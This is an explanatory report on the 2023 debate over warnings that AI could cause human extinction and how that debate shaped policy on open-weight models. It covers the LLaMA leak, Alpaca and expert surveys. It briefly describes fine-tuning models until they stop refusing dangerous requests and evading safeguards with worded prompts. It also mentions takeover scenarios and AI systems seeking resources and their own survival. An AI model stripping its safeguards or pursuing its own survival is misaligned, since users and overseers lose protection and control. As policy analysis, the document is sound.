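# The 2023 debate over AI extinction warnings and its effect on open-source AI policy

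## What are open-weight models, and who was arguing about them in 2023?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone may download, run and change. In 2023 these models became part of a policy dispute that began with the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Until then the claim had circulated mainly within a small research community. Within months newspapers put it on their front pages, governments took it up in official statements, and some of the people who feared catastrophe proposed that states license or halt the training of the most capable models. Critics answered that such rules would in practice shut down open-weight models, and some of them accused large companies of encouraging the fear for that reason. Others thought that open-weight models carry risks because nobody can recall them or control their use.

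### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT takes in text and computes a reply through long chains of arithmetic. The model's weights are the stored numbers used in that arithmetic. During training, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the model while a program gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the developer's objective. The finished weights are saved as a file, which is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of processor time at the cloud prices of early 2024.

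Most of the best-known models of 2023 were closed. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host, either a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The user's text goes to the company's computers, which send back an answer, and the weights stay on those computers. The company can therefore keep logs, refuse a request, cut off a customer or replace the model overnight.

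Researchers use downloaded weights to trace how a model arrives at an output. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire old versions. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to know where a model's biases come from also needs the training data, which most developers of open models do not release.

The holder of the weights can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reported to the president on open models in 2024, gave the example of adding text from a language or culture that the original training data lacked. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. A user can also fine-tune a model that refuses dangerous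 requests until it complies, then share the altered copy. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it to remove safeguards from those models, while other users get around safeguards with cleverly worded prompts. But the developer of a closed model still controls access to the weights, and the NTIA judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

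A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone, which is a large part of the appeal. But the developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's machines, so it can't see what a fraudster does with it either. Some monitoring may still be possible, because many users rent computers from cloud companies or specialised hosts, and a host that knows which models it runs could cooperate with a developer. The biggest models are the most likely to need such commercial data centres, so legal demands are easier to enforce on them than on a small model that fits on a laptop.

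The two arrangements differ most in how a developer can withdraw a model. A company can switch off a service. A developer that has published weights can ask the websites distributing them to take them down, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could stop the downloads.

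There are many compromises between these two arrangements. A developer may give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages. OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2, a family of four language models, publishing progressively larger versions between February and November because it feared people would use them to mass-produce disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse in that time. Kapoor and colleagues call their own split between open and closed "reductive, but useful", and that seems right for 2023, when the argument was mostly about whether the public should get the weights at all.

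### Why "open source" meant different things to different people

Many participants in the 2023 debate said "open-source AI" when "open weights" would have been accurate. For example, Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported for Fortune that Meta would "open source" Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. But the model's terms required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, and barred everyone else from a list of uses.

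The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected at once to Meta's description of LLaMa 2 as open source. Its definition forbids licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of activity. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed the release but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own language models, also applauded the release but called the description misinformation, in a post reproduced in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

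Developers disputed licence terms, and in 2023 nobody had settled what else besides the weights a developer would have to publish for a model to count as open source. A programmer can read a program's source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers. OpenForum Europe wrote in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that a model "is not inherently understandable for a human". The Open Source Initiative's definition, released in October 2024, grants everyone the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the developer to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

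Few well-known models meet that test. In trials reported in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers passed EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Google's T5, among others. Llama 2, Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, failed. The organisation described the results as a learning exercise, not a certification. The definition is contested because it lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share, and some advocates of openness wanted it to require the release of all data.

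The distinction blurred partly because open-source software, which runs a majority of the world's websites, has a good reputation, and firms that released weights stood to benefit from the association. People worried about misuse also had a reasonable ground for ignoring the difference. Their concern is whether the developer has lost control of the weights, and Llama 2 is as hard to recall as Pythia. The strict sense of "open source" matters more when people claim benefits for openness, because outsiders can check far more about Pythia than about Llama 2.

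### Extinction, catastrophe and present harms

People in the debate also feared different things. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans, usually in a scenario where a system more capable than people pursues its own aims and nobody can stop it. Catastrophic risk covers any very large harm, including one that most of humanity would survive. For example, a group could use a model to help it start a pandemic that kills millions. Present harms are already happening, and include biased decisions about jobs or loans, fraud with cloned voices, surveillance, and fake sexual images of real people.

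The case against publishing weights seldom depends on extinction. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed the kinds of misuse that earlier writers had tied to open models and found seven: biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, targeted phishing emails, disinformation, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Most of these harms were already occurring. The researchers said in a footnote that they would leave AI takeover aside.

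Even the names of the categories caused offence. Luke Thorburn and colleagues noted in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) that calling bias a "short-term" problem belittles the people who work on it, and is also wrong, since bias will not go away soon. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that discrimination does not endanger anyone.

The most loaded word was "doomer", which is older than this debate. By 2005, members of internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would begin a lasting decline, used it for people who expected economic ruin to follow. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who has stopped trying, and writers soon applied the word to pessimists about the climate. When the word reached AI, people there already used the slang "p(doom)" for a person's estimate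 of the probability that AI ends in disaster. That term seems to date from 2009 and became widely known in 2023.

Outsiders used "doomer" more than the people it described, often in mockery, although some people working on AI risk in Berkeley reportedly used it among themselves without malice. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word turns an opinion about evidence into an identity and has no fixed meaning. Its author had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of disaster above about 80 per cent, but people at a party gave several different definitions. The label is too vague and too often hostile to be useful for description, so this report uses it only where somebody else did.

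### The parties to the argument

The researchers most worried about extinction came largely from two overlapping communities: rationalists, who discuss online how to reason clearly, and effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They wanted more work on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what people intend, and many wanted governments to slow the most advanced development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in this field, came to favour an international halt or very strict controls.

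Researchers focused on present harms had mostly studied algorithmic bias or the social effects of technology. They wanted companies held to account for systems already in use, and more power for the people on whom those systems are tried. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) goes further and defends a community's right to refuse a harmful technology altogether. According to Thorburn and colleagues, these researchers and those who feared extinction disagreed most deeply about how likely uncontrollable AI was. Those who feared extinction thought it likely if development went on, while the researchers focused on present harms thought it negligible for the foreseeable future or impossible. Resentment added to the disagreement, as some critics of algorithmic harm had lost their jobs for raising it, often at companies that later spent heavily on alignment.

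Open-source developers, including EleutherAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, wanted to study, adapt and share models without asking permission. They also worried about legal liability. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) took up that concern, recommending that the law punish improper use of a model and not hold its developer liable for what strangers do with it.

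OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the weights of their leading models private. This protected their business of selling access and also let them act against misuse, so outsiders had trouble telling principle from commercial interest. Some of the leading companies also called for tighter regulation of their own industry, which increased suspicion about their motives. Meta had commercial interests too. It gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023 and released Llama 2 far more widely that summer, saying that openness was safer and would benefit everyone, but the licence shut out its largest competitors. Stability AI, which had published the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and later Mistral AI also built businesses around published weights.

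Investors are harder to summarise. The most vocal was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 presented faster technological growth as the remedy for nearly every problem. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the manifesto with texts by MIRI and DAIR and found that Andreessen cast entrepreneurs as the agents of progress and regulators as obstacles to it. But one manifesto is not enough to show what investors in general believed. Others had put billions into closed laboratories, and Thorburn and colleagues observed that talk of extinction can attract money because it makes the technology sound immensely powerful.

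People often crossed these lines. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues with Joelle Pineau of Meta, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and the head of the Open Source Initiative. Concern for present harms did not settle the question of openness either, since the same paper found that open image models had added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images, a present harm. Companies were also inconsistent, since Google kept its leading models closed but had published T5.

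Fear of extinction could also lead people to either side of the debate over open weights. Someone who thinks a future model could kill everyone has good reason to oppose publishing its weights, and a halt of the kind MIRI favours would apply to open developers as much as to closed ones. But alignment researchers outside the big companies need weights to experiment on. Eiras and colleagues argued that openness would make extinction less likely by helping that research and by preventing a few organisations from holding all the power. They conceded that debate about such advanced systems is highly speculative, and that not all of them agreed with every view in the paper. The two sides disagree about whether wide access would do more to help people make a dangerous system safe or to help others misuse it, and in 2023 nobody had such a system to test.

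Three claims were in dispute, and a person could hold any one without the others. The first was that talk of extinction drove policy, so that governments acted on it when they might have acted on fraud or bias, or not at all. The second was that the resulting policy threatened open models, because it imposed licences and other duties that developers can meet only if they keep control of their models. The third was that open models are dangerous in their own right, which requires more evidence than showing that someone could do harm with one. The NTIA, with broad support from the companies and civil society groups it consulted, adopted marginal risk as its test, meaning the harm that open weights add to what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

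## How did the claim that AI could cause human extinction spread in 2023?

People were warning that AI could cause human extinction long before 2023. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a newspaper database in June 2023 and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". About 200 came from British newspapers, which quoted the same few people year after year. The astronomer Martin Rees co-founded a centre at Cambridge in 2012 to study threats to the human species, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". As late as 2017, the Guardian reported that the danger, though vast, seemed distant.

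Within six months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people who had invented AI technology or ran the companies selling it were saying in public that it might kill everyone.

### From the pause letter to the one-sentence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. As Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase broad enough to cover many different fears. Few people at the leading laboratories signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter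 lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought a six-month pause was far too short. TIME published his response the same month as *The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down*. He expected everyone on Earth to die if people built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, and he wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs.

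The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, tested how this kind of coverage affected its audience. In April it recruited 350 Americans online, divided them into groups of 50, and questioned each group before and after it read or watched one news item. Among those who read Yudkowsky's article, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by about 11 percentage points, the largest rise for any of the seven items. Groups of 50 are too small to rank the items reliably, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The answers people gave beforehand are more informative. Asked to name three events that could end humanity within a century, 12.3 per cent mentioned AI, up from 6.9 per cent in a similar survey in December 2022. The idea had spread quickly, but about seven in eight people still did not mention it unprompted.

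At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google, saying that he wanted to speak more freely about the harm AI might do. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, which underlie today's language models. Critics could not describe him as an outsider speculating about somebody else's field, as they could Rees and Bostrom.

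By then governments were paying attention. In May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and supported licensing the makers of the most capable models. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies that month, and Downing Street's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that politicians discussed such threats in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November.

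The shortest and best-known warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In 22 words, its signatories called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, who led AI research at Meta.

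Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted that nobody else from Meta had signed either, which the press release emphasized. Microsoft's chief technology officer had signed, as had several people from outside the industry, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Meyer asked McKibben whether he worried about drawing attention away from climate change. McKibben answered that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and he hoped it might deal with one such problem in time.

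The list of companies included the leading closed laboratories but not Meta, so it largely matched the division over releasing model weights. Some critics, such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, later accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction to burden open-source competitors. That explanation fits Hinton and Bengio less well, since neither ran a company that sold access to a closed model.

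Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had kept the text short so that people who agreed that the danger was serious could sign it even if they disagreed about what form it would take or what to do about it. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The Center first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it spread from them to the laboratories, where employees signed it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He also hoped to correct the belief, common even among AI researchers, that "there only are a handful of doomers".

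The statement's brevity also made it easy to sign. The pause letter had called on the laboratories to stop some of their work, and most of their staff did not sign it. The new statement made no specific demands. Meyer suspected that executives liked it because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. This is a little unfair to Altman, who was asking Congress for rules at the time, but the description fits the statement itself. It did not specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or which models were dangerous, so people on either side of the argument over open weights could sign it.

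### What the newspapers printed

One journalist complained in a CNN media newsletter that newsrooms had treated the warning that day as "just another headline" and that some major organisations had not put it on their homepages. The writer compared this to the first weeks of 2020, when newspapers reported on a spreading virus without grasping what it meant. The writer plainly thought the danger was real and formed this impression within a day or so. Still, it doesn't fit well with the common memory of 2023 as a year in which extinction took over the news.

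Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. To measure the change in tone, the researchers used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a person at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

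Because such labels are crude, two annotators also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. The share about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. That category would include talk of extinction, but also any passing reference to "the dangers of AI", so the study does not show how common extinction was as a theme. It also excluded papers behind paywalls, including the New York Times, and covered articles only up to 31 May 2023, one day after the Center's statement.

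In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that each reported at least one harmful effect of AI. They used a language model to summarise the harms and sort them into seven categories, after checking its sorting against 300 examples they had labelled themselves. In the United States, 37.3 per cent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, and 31.1 per cent covered deliberate misuse. In British papers, the figures were 36.8 and 38 per cent respectively.

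Fears of losing control of AI fall mainly under a category for system failures and limitations, which 20 per cent of the American articles touched on. That category also includes ordinary malfunctions, so the share that touched on extinction was probably much smaller. Within the category, Allaham and colleagues noticed that right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards broke easily. They gave examples of this contrast but did not count how often it occurred.

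On this evidence, extinction was a minor theme in the press, even after the warnings. If people remember it as the main theme, that is probably because three chief executives and two Turing Award winners signed warnings about it, which rarely happens with stories about fraud.

### "Half of AI researchers"

People who wanted to show that the fear went beyond a few famous names often claimed that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. The group lists articles from 2023 in the New York Times, the Economist, Politico and elsewhere that cited its survey.

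In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts sent a survey to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some incomplete, a response rate of 17 per cent. To keep the survey short, it put many of the questions to only a random part of the sample, so a given result can be based on far fewer than 738 people.

For one question, respondents assumed that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 per cent. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that 48 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent, while 25 per cent gave it zero. The "extremely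 bad" category could also include outcomes other than extinction.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, saw this problem and added two questions to address it. For the first, people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 149 people answered, and their median was 5 per cent. For the second, a different group of 162 people estimated the probability of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, so at least half of them said 10 per cent or more. The famous statistic is therefore correct for about 160 people and one wording, provided that "extinction" also covers a future in which humans survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs.

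The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI might end humanity and so cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. AI Impacts suggested that the inconsistency might come from chance differences between the two groups, or from the well-known error of judging a detailed story more likely than a vague one. Grace added that typical answers were close to the divide between 5 and 10 per cent, so a few replies could move the median from one to the other. Some readers also took the 5 per cent to mean that one researcher in twenty expected disaster, so AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explained that it was the probability given by the median researcher.

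The next survey, in 2023, was much bigger. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 of them answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. Another 655 were asked only about the next hundred years, and their median was also 5 per cent. The median for the question about losing control was again 10 per cent.

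IFLScience quoted the researchers as saying that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at "greater than 10 percent". They must have meant 10 per cent or more, since more than half of a group cannot be above a median of 10 per cent. In the larger sample, the popular claim therefore held only at the upper end of the range. It would have been more accurate to say "between two fifths and a half".

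Only 15 per cent of the people invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey replied, and they may have been the ones most worried about AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gave several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and her team paid people to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it asked about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5 per cent. Grace was defending her own work, and nobody knows what the other 85 per cent would have said, but it is hard to see how activists could have produced that result.

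The meaning of the number is less clear. In 2022 the researchers' forecasts of when machines would outdo people at every task varied from 29 years to 46, depending on whether Grace's team asked for a date or a probability. People who are that sensitive to phrasing may write "5 per cent" when they mean that something is unlikely but possible. Grace herself wrote that there was little reason to think such forecasts highly reliable. She valued them because they refuted the assumption that nobody working in AI was worried. They do refute it, but a government cannot use them to judge how large the danger is.

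Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered almost the same question as the researchers had in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Its members had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI systems could do considerably more.

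Newer surveys of experts have mostly asked about something other than extinction. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wrote to 1,090 people, mainly people who had published machine-learning papers, and got 111 replies. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The figures add up to 120 per cent, so around a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

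Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the arguments for worry. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain useful things, such as resources and their own survival. Field concluded that AI safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. But the respondents' lack of worry could also explain their lack of knowledge, because people who find a subject far-fetched seldom read about it.

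The largest recent exercise is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as they were. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, it put the chance at 21.5 per cent.

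Those numbers include catastrophes well short of extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with the far less alarming median of 5 per cent for extinction. In this study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths. For extinction, Saeri and colleagues cited an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants estimated a chance of roughly 3 per cent this century.

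Experts still do not agree about extinction. The bigger change is that people in the AI industry now sign stronger statements. In 2023, executives signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to nothing and avoided a letter that asked for a pause. In 2026, employees and executives of AI laboratories are signing calls to slow development. Signing is still easier than stopping, but the warnings have become harder to dismiss as advertising, since a slowdown would delay the products these companies sell.

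### Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

The most common objection to the warnings of 2023 was that they distracted from the existing risks of AI. On the day of the Center's statement, the computational linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations were doing "in the name of 'A.I.'" and not about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. In another post, which Goudarzi quoted, she compared the industry to someone shouting about a monster so that nobody would notice the industry's data theft, energy use and biased systems. The editors of Nature called in June for constructive action on existing risks instead of fearmongering about existential risk. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, saw the warnings as a diversion tactic by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

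Critics usually took only a few sentences to argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to set out the full argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction supposedly attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while recommending that they regulate themselves, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. Together, these effects would leave less attention for existing harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect had occurred, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

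Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is enough to explain the increase. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, where they normally play down the dangers of their products. Politicians in Washington and California had continued to act on deepfakes, fraud and bias. They conceded that regulators might sometimes have to choose between measures, since removing biased material from training data, for instance, might not reduce the risk of extinction.

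One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they were not neutral judges. They showed that attention to present harms had not fallen, but it might still have grown faster without the extinction warnings, and there is no way to test this.

An experiment can get closer to that comparison by showing the warnings to some people and not to others. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers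 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

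Participants' concern about immediate harms mostly did not change. In the first experiment, their ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi reported only one sign that reading about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Because the researchers were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance, they applied a statistical correction. The drop then narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference well within what chance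 would produce.

This is good evidence that reading an alarming story about the future does not make a person stop caring about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about 2023 as a whole, because five headlines are little exposure and by 2024 even the control group had seen a year of such stories.

A larger difficulty is that many critics were not talking about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

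This objection is serious because institutions, unlike survey respondents, have to choose which dangers to work on. A respondent can rate one worry higher on a ten-point scale without lowering another, but a ministry has a limited number of officials and can bring only so many bills before parliament, and a foundation that pays for research on one danger has less money for the rest. Such decisions could affect open-weight models. Whether a government would require a licence to publish weights depended on what a fairly small number of officials believed and whom they invited to advise them, and they could have made that decision even while the public remained as worried about fraud and lost jobs as before.

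## Which open releases were attacked in 2023, and on what grounds?

Meta drew most of the criticism of open releases in 2023, as the largest company giving away the weights of a powerful language model. Politicians and security researchers mostly worried that people would use open models for fraud, harassment or weapons. Critics who feared extinction generally accepted that the models of 2023 were too weak to cause it, but objected that developers who published weights then would keep doing so when models became dangerous.

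### LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that few researchers could study large models because training and running them took so much computing power, which held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta approved researchers for access case by case, under a licence that forbade commercial use, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

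Meta's restriction on access to its language model lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), and copies spread from there. The newsletter AI Snake Oil said thousands of people had access to the model, so a leak was unsurprising. It guessed that the motive was resentment, since many people in technology think it is unjust for companies to hoard such models.

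Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove one copy of the leaked model as an unauthorised distribution of its property, and that copy went offline, Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported. Other copies stayed online. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the company still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

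The first objections were about misuse. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release a terrible idea. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic to what Meta had attempted, but he told CyberScoop in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the leak had produced the worst of both arrangements, because the public still had little access while any malicious actor who wanted the model could get it.

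Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about the trend. He wrote in his newsletter that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each new one in circulation raised the chance that somebody would discover "a genuinely dangerous feature". He thought that Meta was using openness to distinguish itself from its rivals and that this encouraged a race to the bottom. Anthropic competed with Meta and kept its own weights private, but Clark could still be right about the incentives.

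Ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply others could build on LLaMA. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

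The test was small, and the students were judging their own work. They reported that Alpaca produced made-up information more often than the OpenAI model did. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, cautioned in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA. Meta had already done the expensive part of the process, and the $600 paid only for the last step. But anyone with the leaked weights could now take the same step, and other groups soon published their own versions.

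Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because they had not designed adequate safety measures. They acknowledged that their recipe would help people who wanted to cause harm, but thought it would also prompt researchers to work on defences. They also thought that once the recipe was public, releasing the data and code added little further danger. They withheld the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They closed their public demo, which had a content filter, after about a week because of hosting costs and the filter's shortcomings, but left the code online.

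### The letter from Blumenthal and Hawley

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. They listed "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms". The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction a week earlier, but the senators did not mention extinction or any scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate subcommittee where Sam Altman had called for licensing in May, and they proposed a licensing framework in September.

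The senators' main example was a request for a note in the voice of somebody's son who needs money to get out of trouble. They wrote that ChatGPT refused but LLaMA produced the note, and that LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The comparison is a little uneven, because ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a general-purpose base for researchers to adapt. But the senators were objecting to Meta's decision to release it with so few protections. They thought Meta should have foreseen the leak, and they found no sign in its published documents that it had considered the consequences.

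The senators had less evidence of actual harm. They mentioned people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they wrote that Stanford had taken Alpaca down over incorrect information and troubling responses. The researchers had closed only the demonstration, partly because of its cost. The letter's most serious examples involved other models. People had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic deepfakes, and had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and financial fraud. The senators argued that companies could respond to abuse more effectively when their models were closed.

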